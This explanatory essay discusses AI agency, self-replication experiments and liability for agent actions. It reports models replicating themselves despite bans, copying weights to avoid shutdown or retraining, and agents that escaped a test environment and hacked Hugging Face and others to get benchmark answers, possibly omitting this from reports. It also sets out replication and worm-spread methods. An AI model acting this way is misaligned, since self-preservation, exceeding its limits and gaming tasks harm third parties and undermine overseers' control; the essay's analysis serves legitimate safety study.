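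Many people act on norms that are not their own. A clerk who files documents by a rule he thinks pointless is still filing documents. Sceptics accept that an agent can make external commands its own, but they reply that the clerk has a life in which keeping the job matters, and a model has nothing comparable. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) identifies the point of disagreement. Its working definition requires perception, action and goal-directedness, and allows any goal, whereas stronger definitions, common in work on living organisms, require goals that are in some way the agent's own.

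Of the conditions, self-maintenance seems the least relevant to acting. Two personal agents could handle identical inboxes in identical ways, even if the user pays the server bill for one while the other has to earn the money for its own server by doing small jobs and shuts down if it fails. The second is closer to the bacterium, and the sceptics could reasonably say that it has more at stake. But it would be odd to say that only the second agent deletes emails. Identifying systems for which things can go well or badly is important, but it doesn't settle whether a user's inbox is safe.

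In a discussion titled "LLMs are not (autonomous) agents", Barandiaran and Almendros still allow that extended language models might already count as autonomous agents if the term just means an automatic system that handles a sequence of tasks efficiently. They also leave open that some future digital system could be an agent in their full sense, which they think could be dangerous because a system that makes its own norms could also revolt.

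### Agency by degrees

Other researchers doubt that a single line between agents and other programs is worth drawing. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. The capacities are representing its surroundings and options, having goals, assigning expected values to possible actions, choosing on that basis, planning and monitoring a sequence of steps, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this without outside control.

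A sponge larva scores low on the capacities that make up agency. It has no proper nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts itself when there is dust also scores low. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either some claim to agency, as long as people keep the limits in mind. A grain of sand in a current may follow a path like the larva's, but it doesn't use information to get anywhere. Early chatbots only reacted to prompts, whereas a system that checks film times, reads reviews, recalls what a user likes and buys a ticket scores higher on several capacities. Chai and Railton list Claude Code and OpenClaw among current digital agents. These systems mostly get their final goals from people and are free to choose only subgoals and plans. On this view,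 that lowers their score on one capacity but doesn't disqualify them as agents.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets three minimum requirements for an agent and rates the systems that meet them. An agent must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a record of the environment's state that influences its decisions. Simple chatbots fail all three requirements. Models with tools are an edge case, because whether they pass depends on how engineers have connected the tools. Systems that pass are rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. Bent rates a personal assistant that manages a calendar, travel and phone calls as intermediate on every dimension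 except learning, where it is rated threshold.

Bent calls the result "agenticness" and deliberately avoids the philosophical word "agency". Sceptics can therefore agree that a system is highly agentic in Bent's sense and still deny that it acts. Bent answers the objection that five dimensions oversimplify by saying that they are at least better than one word and that researchers can add more. Bent concedes that the ratings are qualitative and that the field still needs ways to measure them.

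The sceptics' best reply is that a profile can conceal a difference in kind. A bacterium can barely plan and a coding agent can plan well, yet on the embodied view only the bacterium acts, and no improvement in planning would change that. A profile also gives no overall ranking unless somebody decides how much each capacity counts. Chai and Railton therefore avoid ranking and speak of points in a many-dimensional space. That is sensible for research, but someone deciding whether to connect a system to a bank account needs to know which capacities matter for that decision. Acting on feedback from the environment matters more there than, for example, having goals of one's own.

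### The five cases compared

The next table applies each test to the system as it runs, without its designers.

| Test | Stored file | Single query | Scripted workflow | Coding agent | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions affect later input (Franklin and Graesser) | No | No, unless its own text counts as the environment | No, the model never sees the result | Yes, during a run | Yes, across many runs |
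| Dennett's intentional stance | No behaviour to predict | Some use | Little use beyond reading the script | Useful | Useful |
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Nothing to compare | Too little evidence | Probably device | Probably agent | Probably agent, if goals can change |
| Done for a reason (Davidson) | No | Disputed | Disputed for the label, no for moving the email | Disputed | Disputed |
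| Adapts when actions have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Only if told of the change, and if someone follows the answer | No | Yes, if the change is visible | Yes, and notes can preserve the lesson |
| Individuality, own norms and asymmetry (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde) | No | No | No | No, but some asymmetry | No, but more asymmetry |
| Minimum requirements (Bent) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

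Several entries are judgements about a typical system, not experimental results, especially in the rows for Kenton and colleagues and for Orseau and colleagues, whose method has only four balloons as goals. A coding agent that ignores its test results would no longer get a "yes" in the causal row.

Whether a system is an agent depends on whether what it finds out can change what it does next, so the personal agent's ability to start its own tasks makes little difference. That ability strengthens the case that the system is the source of what it does, but the coding agent already passes every test that the personal agent passes. A heartbeat works by the same kind of timer that starts a script every night, and that timer doesn't make the scripted workflow any more of an agent.

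The workflow is the easiest case to change. If someone swapped the "complaint" and "order" folders now, the program would misfile every complaint until a person noticed. If its programmers added a few lines that showed the model the contents of each folder after every move and let it choose the next step, the model could find a complaint among the orders, move it back and handle the remaining emails differently. It would then pass the causal test it had failed before, with the same weights file.

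## How acting differs from replicating

The number of copies of a weights file does not affect the result of any of these tests. Yet warnings about AI that "spreads" or "escapes" often treat copying and acting as the same thing. Biologists had a similar problem when they tried to say what natural selection selects, and their terms are useful for models too.

### Replicators, vehicles and interactors

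In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins distinguished genes from the organisms that carry them. Genes are replicators, which persist as a series of copies. He called organisms survival machines, and later vehicles. A rabbit eats, runs from foxes and dies within a few years, but some stretches of its DNA have lasted for millions of years through copying. The rabbit itself is not copied, so if it loses an ear, its young are still born with two.

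Dawkins listed three properties that make a good replicator. Its copies are accurate (fidelity), there are many of them (fecundity), and they last long enough to be copied again (longevity).

A weights file has excellent fidelity. If copying gets each bit wrong with probability $u$, a file of $L$ bits arrives without an error with probability

$$(1-u)^L \approx e^{-uL}$$

The 200 GB file in the earlier example has 1.6 trillion bits, so at one error per trillion bits, only 20 per cent of copies would be perfect. But software can compare checksums and repeat a faulty transfer, which makes nearly every copy exact. A human child, by contrast, has several dozen mutations that neither parent had. Fecundity is also high, since a copy takes minutes, but longevity is limited because people delete a model once a better one comes out.

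In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins added that a replicator can be active or passive. A sheet of paper in a photocopier is an active replicator if its contents affect how many copies people make, as a good joke might. The weights of a public model are active in this sense, because people download a capable model more often than a poor one.

In *Individuality and Selection* (1980), the philosopher David Hull kept the term "replicator" but replaced "vehicle" with "interactor", because "vehicle" suggests a driver inside. An interactor deals as a whole with its environment, and its success or failure determines which replicators persist. Selection requires both roles, although one thing can fill both.

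With language models, the weights are the replicator and a running system is the interactor. A running system can cause the weights to spread without copying them itself. For example, if agents that use one company's model fix more bugs, more customers pay for the service, and the company copies the weights onto more servers.

An interactor need not be an agent. A dandelion seed with a better parachute travels further and leaves more descendants, so it is an interactor in Hull's sense, but it doesn't observe where the wind has taken it and adjust its course. Hull's distinction therefore explains how copying and acting can be separate, but it isn't enough to identify agents.

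### How selection can imitate purpose

Selection can happen without anything involved having a goal. It requires that copies differ, that their own copies inherit the differences, and that some variants leave more copies than others.

Take 1,000 chain letters, one of which contains an added sentence that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain. Suppose that letters with the threat lead to 10 per cent more copies in each round. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the average numbers of copies per letter with and without the threat, the odds of finding a threatening letter after $t$ rounds are

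$$\text{odds}_t = \text{odds}_0 \times \left(\frac{w_A}{w_B}\right)^t$$

The odds of a letter being threatening start at 1 to 999. If they grow by a factor of 1.1 each round, threatening letters make up half the total after 73 rounds and 99.9 per cent after 146. Whoever added the threat may have been joking, and the letters themselves have no plans, but anyone who saw only the later letters would think that a manipulative author had designed them to frighten people into copying. There is a reason why most of the letters contain the threat, but nobody had to have it in mind. Daniel Dennett called this kind of reason a free-floating rationale.

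Real chain letters change in this way. In 2003, Charles Bennett, Ming Li and Bin Ma published a family tree of 33 versions of one letter. They reconstructed the tree from copyists' changes, much as biologists reconstruct the descent of species from DNA.

Kenton and colleagues' causal test distinguishes this apparent purpose from actual pursuit of a goal. Suppose people start throwing away every letter that threatens them. Threatening letters disappear and friendlier ones become more common, so the population adapts, but no individual letter changes its text in response. The newsletter agent, however, changes its own behavior when it loses one email: it reads "deleted" and switches tools.

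Natural selection produced foxes, which pursue prey, and dandelion seeds, which pursue nothing, so a history of selection doesn't show whether the result pursues anything. Reinforcement learning is somewhat like selection because it makes successful actions more probable, and it can produce a model that adapts within a run.

Selection requires variation, which exact copying doesn't produce. Most variation comes from people who fine-tune a public model and publish the result. If users prefer a variant that flatters them, its weights will spread further than those of a blunter one. This can happen even if no developer wanted a flattering model and the model does nothing to get itself downloaded.

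### Von Neumann's description and machinery

In a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann explained how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. The obvious plan of giving the machine a complete description of itself fails because that description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann avoided this by using the description in two different ways. His machine has a constructor $A$, which builds whatever a description specifies, and a copier $B$, which duplicates a description without interpreting it. A controller $C$ runs them in order and puts the new description into the new machine. With $\Phi(X)$ for the description of a machine $X$, the steps are

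$$A + \Phi(X) \rightarrow X$$

$$B + \Phi(X) \rightarrow \Phi(X)$$

Now let $X$ be the whole machine $A+B+C$. The constructor builds a second $A+B+C$ and the copier makes a second $\Phi(A+B+C)$. Together these form a complete duplicate that can repeat the process. The description only has to specify the machinery, because the copier copies the description itself.

Cells turned out to work similarly. Some enzymes copy DNA regardless of what it codes for, while other machinery reads it to make proteins. The scheme also explains why a change to the description passes to all later generations, while damage to the machinery, like the rabbit's lost ear, ends with that individual.

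Copying a weights file does not run the model, and the file doesn't specify the inference program or the harness. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) describe their AI system, when stored, as a folder containing the model's parameters and the harness code. When the system is running, it consists of two processes, one that computes the model's outputs and one that runs the agent's loop.

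Von Neumann imagined his self-replicating machine surrounded by spare parts. An AI system likewise needs computers that somebody else built, with electricity and an operating system, so no model replicates entirely by itself. Experiments on self-replication differ mainly in how much the researchers supply.

### Copying and acting in four combinations

| | Acts | Does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of it spread | A bacterium; an agent that installs itself on other machines | A downloaded weights file; a chain letter |
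| No copies of it spread | A mule; an agent on a company's servers | A pebble; a weights file that never leaves its disk |

Something can act without reproducing. A mule pulls carts and avoids holes in the road, but it almost never has young. An AI agent on a company's servers also acts without replicating. The company has probably put the weights on hundreds of machines, but its engineers made those copies, as they would with a spreadsheet program. The agent is the running system, with its task, context and accounts, and nobody has duplicated those. Copying the weights does not copy the agent, just as copying a rabbit's DNA does not copy the rabbit. The weights belong with the downloaded file, among things that are copied but do not act.

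A chain letter is clearly not an agent, because the people who receive it do all the acting. Computer viruses are harder to classify. A virus inserts its code into other programs and runs when they run, so it spreads without anyone deciding to copy it. It is also an interactor, since antivirus software removes some variants and misses others. But a simple virus only follows fixed steps, such as checking whether a file already contains its code and adding the code if not. That makes it close to the thermostat, and it is not an agent in the working sense. This is true even if it deletes every file on a disk, because agency in this sense depends on whether something chooses its next step in light of the last one, not on how much damage it does.

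A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine across a network. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, point out that traditional worms such as WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, exploit a fixed set of flaws. Once administrators repair those flaws, the worm can't spread any further. The researchers built an experimental worm around a language model, which can revise its approach after a failure. Like the bacterium, this worm both acts and replicates.

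Small devices can't run the model, so the worm's copies on them have no weights and send their queries to a more powerful machine that the worm has already taken over. Such a copy can act only while the connection lasts and the other machine is running, so it seems more accurate to call it part of the existing system than a new one. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, by Pan and colleagues (2025), makes the same point about closed models. An agent that uses one can copy its harness to a new machine, but the copy still depends on the server of the company that runs the model, so the company can stop both the original and the copy.

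### When copying is itself an action

The harness handles copying a file like any other tool call. When a model emits a command that copies its own weights to another disk, the same step is both an action by the agent and a replication of the model. But the result is just another stored file. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights, the harness and the prompt as the parts a working replica needs. The target machine also needs an inference program and enough memory to run the model.

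AI agents trying to replicate themselves have failed in ways that a file copy could not. In some of the 2024 trials by Pan and colleagues, the agent did not recognise that it had to start the model as well as the harness. In others, it started a dummy server in place of the model. One agent suspected a conflict between two programs and shut down the process that ran its own model, which ended the run.

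Air and colleagues directly measured the gap between copying and replicating. In 37 runs, Claude Opus 4.5 got a set of weights onto the target machine 32 times. The copied model answered requests in only six of those runs.

Researchers disagree about what counts as replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires a complete, functional replica on other machines. A second copy on the same device, which was enough in the main 2024 experiment, would not count. Von Neumann's standard is stricter in another respect, because the new machine must be able to build the next one. A replica that answers a test question but can't replicate again would not meet his standard.

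### What agents have managed to copy

The 2024 experiment by Pan and colleagues is the easiest of the main tests. They told two systems to make a running copy of themselves on the same device, with ten trials each. The system using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded five times, and the one using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded nine times. In a further test, they told each system to pass the instruction on to its copy, and both produced a complete chain of copies at least once.

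In 2025 Pan and colleagues moved the task to a separate virtual machine and supplied the credentials for it. They tested 32 systems, again with ten trials each and an explicit instruction to replicate. Eleven succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in 70 per cent of trials. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good personal computer. Ten trials are too few to rule out the ability in the other 21, because a system with a true success rate of 20 per cent would still have about an 11 per cent chance ($0.8^{10}$) of failing all ten.

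RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, tests the component skills of replication separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, obtaining weights, setting up a model on new machines and keeping it there. According to Air and colleagues' summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups, with a task counted as a success if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. This measure is generous because, if attempts are independent, a 6.7 per cent chance of success on each is enough to score 50 per cent.

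The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at setting up a copy and keeping access to it. All the tasks are simplified, and scoring them separately overstates what a system could do from start to finish. If four independent stages each had a 60 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed only 13 per cent of the time.

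In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the stages. They told agents to break into a target computer and set up a working copy of a model there. The targets were deliberately easy. Each had suitable processors, one simple weakness and no further defences, and the prompt named the machine. The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights are on company servers, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B's weights.

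| Model running the agent | Weights copied | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Working replicas | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |

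The rates people usually quote leave out refusals, which makes a large difference for Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-5.4. Progress between versions was still fast. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had succeeded in 6 per cent of its 36 runs. It had gained full control of the target in every run, so it failed only at setting up the replica.

The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is impressive evidence of skill, but Opus did not replicate. Like a reed warbler raising a cuckoo, it did all the work, but the copies were of another model, Qwen. Any further spread would therefore depend on what Qwen can do.

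The researchers tested further spread by letting replicas of Qwen3.5-122B attack new targets. Without refusals, 9 per cent of runs succeeded at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. If success at each step is independent, a chain with one attempt per step would complete all three steps about once in a thousand tries. Each step had a different target, so the decline doesn't show that the copies got worse. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three copies across machines in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single prompt. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

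In October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman, estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models may be months away from replicating on cheap household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole process in simplified tests, which left out some security steps according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). A Chinese news account, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), adds that GLM-5.2 was spreading a different model with 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 copied it to all eight machines in four of five runs and to seven in the other. The model that acted was again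 not the model being copied, although the forecast is about small models that would copy themselves.

### Ability and inclination

All these experiments measure whether a system can replicate if it tries (capability), not whether it tries without an instruction (propensity). The UK AI Security Institute defines self-replication as creating copies without an explicit prompt, but its RepliBench scores measure only the skills involved. The institute had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts.

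In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the propensity to replicate in 21 models. In one scenario, an agent had to keep an online service fast as demand rose. It could start more copies of itself, but the researchers did not explicitly tell it to. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5 72B both replicated in all ten of their trials, but they behaved very differently. Claude made 20 copies in total, never more than the task needed, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded the need every time.

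Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models tend towards uncontrolled self-replication under pressure. That is a strong reading of the scenario, because starting more copies of an overloaded service is a normal response that ordinary software performs routinely, and in this setup it took one command. An agent that starts six copies when two would be enough may just be bad at judging demand. Qwen3-32B overshot in 80 per cent of trials when it reasoned first and in all of them when it did not, which also suggests poor judgement.

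In a more worrying variation of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, although this conflicted with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating altogether, and o4-mini's rate fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every trial despite the ban, though it again made no more copies than necessary.

Other evidence comes from situations designed to provoke copying. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which a system working on an unrelated task came across a plan to shut it down and copied itself before that could happen. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. These results establish that the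 behaviour can occur, but they give little indication of how often it would occur in ordinary use, where the Institute has not seen it.

Air and colleagues also give a reason to expect more self-copying by agents. An agent with a long task does better if it keeps running, so copying itself could become a useful step towards almost any goal. The agent would then be choosing to copy itself as a means to its goal, unlike a chain letter, which spreads without making any choice.

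A person can also give a model the inclination to replicate with a one-sentence instruction. In the demonstration across four countries, each agent copied the original prompt to its replica, so every generation received the instruction to replicate. A low propensity to replicate in the model's weights is little protection against such an instruction unless the model refuses it. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its first 124 runs, but the refusals were inconsistent, and framing the request differently could avoid them.

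### When copies multiply

Being able to make a copy is not enough for a population to grow. Suppose that each copy makes $k$ attempts before it stops, and that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. On average it leaves $kp$ new copies, and after $n$ generations one original has

$$(kp)^n$$

descendants in the latest generation. The number grows only if $kp > 1$. With $p = 0.2$, each copy needs more than five attempts.

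| Attempts per copy, with $p = 0.2$ | Average new copies per copy | Expected copies in generation 10 | Chance that the line eventually dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 100% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 6 | 63% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1,024 | 16% |

The last column gives the smallest solution $q$ of $q = (1 - p + pq)^k$. This holds because a line dies out only if every attempt either fails or starts a line that itself dies out. With exactly five attempts, the average number of copies stays at one, but every line still eventually dies out by chance. Even with six, most lines that start from a single copy die out.

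The counts from Palisade's three steps (9 of 47, 10 of 114 and 6 of 94) would require at least 6, 12 and 16 attempts per copy. With refusals included, the first and third steps would require 14 and 71. Those rates apply only to easy targets whose location the agent already knew. If just a share $s$ of the machines that an agent tries are suitable, the condition becomes

$$kps > 1$$

Defenders can reduce $p$ by repairing weaknesses, $s$ by isolating machines with powerful processors, and $k$ by finding copies sooner. Air and colleagues put the time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes. If each attempt takes an hour and $p = 0.2$, defenders can stop the growth by removing every copy within five hours, even if all targets are suitable. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would allow 240 attempts. But if only one machine in a hundred is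 suitable, $kps$ is 240 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.48, and the population still shrinks. Air and colleagues consider finding reachable machines that can run the model the likely main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Cheap devices would matter mainly because their large number raises $s$. Zhou and Freeman expect replication on them to be slow, with a doubling time of days. At three days per doubling, one copy would become about a million in two months if nothing stopped it.

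Growth also ends when the targets run out. Guan and colleagues released their worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. After seven days it had spread to 20.4 machines over 5.1 generations, on average. That is roughly the total if each copy made 1.5 others for five generations. But this rate has to fall soon afterwards on such a small network, so it can't be projected onto the internet.

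What one generation learns can change the result for the next. 华尔街见闻 reports that when copies in the Anthropic study passed on notes about problems they had solved, the success rate for getting a model running rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent. If getting a model running were the only obstacle and each copy had two attempts, $kp$ would rise from 0.9 to 1.68, and a shrinking population would start to grow with no change to the weights. In von Neumann's terms, the notes have become part of the description. Genes don't record what an animal learned during its life, but an agent's replica can start with everything its predecessor wrote down.

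### The reach of a single agent

An agent can affect many people without copying itself. A single installation of OpenClaw deleted hundreds of Summer Yue's emails. An agent with access to a company's mailing list could write to a million customers with one tool call. A thousand replicas on machines with no useful data or access might have less effect than that one agent.

Copies on poor hardware also act slowly. According to 华尔街见闻, the Anthropic researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes at $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 40-token command takes about a minute and three quarters. They calculated that two million such devices could run 133,000 copies, which together would produce as much as about 40 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, renting 40 H100s would cost between $100 and $160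 an hour.

Replication would take far more work than renting the same computing power, which anyone with a credit card can do. Its advantage is that no single company can switch the copies off. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to prepare for a world where such replicators "are here to stay".

An engineer can stop one agent on a company's server by ending its process and revoking its credentials. If there are 1,000 independent copies, removing 99 per cent of them leaves ten. If each of those makes two new copies, and each new copy does the same, the seventh generation will have more than 1,000 copies.

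## Who answers for what an agent does

Removing every copy of an agent does not restore the files it deleted or refund the payments it made. Somebody bears that loss, and it is harder to say who should when no person reviewed or acted on the model's output before it caused the damage.

A chatbot's output usually does harm through someone who acts on it, such as a user who reads a wrong dose, believes it and takes the pills. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the chain between an earlier cause and the harm. By this principle, a shop that sells a kitchen knife normally does not cause a stabbing committed with it. The user who took the pills was misinformed, so the chain may still lead back to whoever offered the chatbot. But the user could have noticed the mistake, and may share the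 blame for missing it.

When a model outputs a tool call to delete a folder, the harness carries it out with no person in between. People earlier trained the model, set its permissions, connected the accounts and typed the task, but none of them decided to delete that folder. An approval step gives a person that decision, although experienced users often let the software approve everything.

### What each party controls and can foresee

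A hypothetical dental practice uses an agent to order supplies, and the agent orders 4,000 boxes of gloves instead of 40. One company trained the model. Another company, the deployer, built the agent on that model and sells the service to the practice, which is the user.

The developer chose the training data, the rewards and the tests before release. It could have foreseen orders like this one, though not this particular order, since it has never seen the practice's account. If one order in 200,000 goes badly wrong and agents using the model place 3 million orders a day, about 15 go badly wrong every day. Similarly, a railway company can estimate how many accidents a worn track will cause without knowing which train will derail. A developer that publishes its model's weights can still make such estimates before release, but it cannot afterwards correct or withdraw the copies that other people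 run.

The deployer controls the harness, the tools and the default permissions, so it could have required approval for large orders. American courts sometimes judge carelessness by a formula from the judge Learned Hand, who proposed in 1947 that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose that the practice places two orders a week above $500 and that checking each takes a minute of an employee's time at $30 an hour. The checks cost $52 a year. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a mistaken order that costs $20,000, the expected loss is $200, so leaving out the check was careless. The difficulty lies in estimating $P$. The developer has test results for the model, and the deployer has logs of what happened in use, but neither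 necessarily shows them to the other.

The user chooses the task and which accounts the agent can use, and sometimes the settings. Summer Yue controlled all of these when OpenClaw deleted her emails, but she had less chance than the harness's programmers to foresee that a summary would drop her instruction to wait. A user who switches off a warning because it is annoying has less of an excuse.

The system produced the number 4,000. It could also, in a limited sense, have foreseen the problem, because the same model, if asked, would probably answer that a small practice doesn't need so many gloves. If responsibility depended only on control and foresight, the system would be a serious candidate for it.

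The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, has asked whether the human parties better able to identify and reduce risks should bear more of the responsibility. That principle is reasonable, but the party best able to prevent a harm varies from case to case. Setting a spending limit is the deployer's job. But if a model breaks into other people's computers to finish an ordinary task, a deployer such as a dentist can neither detect nor repair the fault in the model.

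### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models behind the agents, was running them and had set the task, so, unusually, there was no separate deployer or customer to share the blame.

According to OpenAI (2026), the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Their task was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can exploit known software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the benchmark's answers.

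The companies disclosed limited damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models or software packages, but was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services.

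Later findings made the problem look larger. In September the Australian government announced that OpenAI's agents had hacked an agency holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agents had accessed non-public information and gained the ability to write to file servers. The attack happened in June, but OpenAI didn't tell the government until 10 September (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found further attacks, including one on the University of New Mexico's digital library. It found strong evidence of similar activity as early as March, months before the earliest activity OpenAI had acknowledged, and some evidence that it continued into mid-September, after OpenAI had announced stricter controls.

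OpenAI controlled nearly everything that mattered in the July test. According to its technical report on the incident, the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI had a reason to leave off safeguards that block hacking, since a test with them in place would partly measure the safeguards. But this doesn't explain the lack of an effective alarm, because software that only alerts an engineer when an agent attacks another company need not lower the benchmark score.

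Outside experts largely agreed about this. Stephen Casper of Harvard, quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), was surprised to learn that OpenAI had only just started monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, which he thinks should be standard. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur formerly at Meta, called the test "totally normal" but said that OpenAI should probably have isolated its test environment from the rest of the world. Common practice is a weak excuse in any case. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried them.

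OpenAI has since imposed stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". In Hand's formula, slower research is the burden $B$, and OpenAI accepted it only after the breach. Whether it should have done so earlier depends on how likely such a breach looked in June, and outsiders know too little about OpenAI's earlier tests to calculate that. If Transluce's dating is right, though, OpenAI's own logs or its victims' servers had contained warnings for months.

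An agent's owner has to be identified before anyone can be held responsible for what it does. When Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, it didn't know who was behind the attack or which model the agents used. OpenAI identified itself five days after the public disclosure, and the Australian agency waited about three months. Until the owner is known, a victim has no one to sue, and an owner who stays silent may never face a claim.

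No court has decided who owes what for the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that he called for $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence and for the release of the details.

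### Whether the agents went rogue

Many reports described the agents as rogue. In *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Cameron (2026) also wrote that the agent "ran amok". OpenAI's post described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and did not use "rogue" or "ran amok".

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejects the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker, adding that the system had basically cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He says hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task, though he doesn't suggest that the model had developed malicious goals.

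The two men mostly agree about what happened but differ over what an instruction contains. Woodward takes the instruction to be the stated objective. He thinks a system still pursuing that objective has not gone rogue, because going rogue would require a goal of its own. Hobbhahn also includes the limits that everyone involved would take for granted. If an employee is told to get a contract signed by Friday and forges the signature, he has met the deadline, but no employer would accept that he did what he was told.

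Hobbhahn's argument is stronger. Woodward's word "cheat" makes sense only if there was a rule to break, and the stated objective contained no rule against stealing the answers. The benchmark was also meant to test whether the agents could solve its problems, and copying the solutions would have raised their score without showing that they could. But Woodward is right that this requires no rebellion, since reinforcement learning can also reward cheating that goes undetected.

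Transluce's findings also count against the simplest version of Woodward's explanation, that a system told to hack went on hacking. In the cases Transluce examined, the agents were doing ordinary data retrieval and, without anyone asking for an attack, turned to hacking when they couldn't find the information on public pages.

It is also unclear which run, if any, chose to attack. The questions Fortune (2026) reported in July included whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking, or whether its subagents' values had drifted from its own. If a subagent made that choice and left it out of its report, the top-level agent's run may have pursued an acceptable plan throughout. Which run made the choice matters for repairing the system but makes little difference to OpenAI's responsibility, because OpenAI set up both runs.

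Woodward called it "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get that far, and Hobbhahn said that a company building AI has to be able to contain it. The word "rogue" may mislead readers by making them think of a rogue employee, who takes part of the blame away from the employer, which a model can't do.

### Whether responsibility can fall on no one

Being answerable for an act takes more than having caused it. An answerable party can understand a demand for reasons, has something to lose if the reasons are bad, and can make amends. An agent can operate without approval and meet none of these conditions. For example, a guard dog decides for itself whom to bite, but its owner has to compensate the victim.

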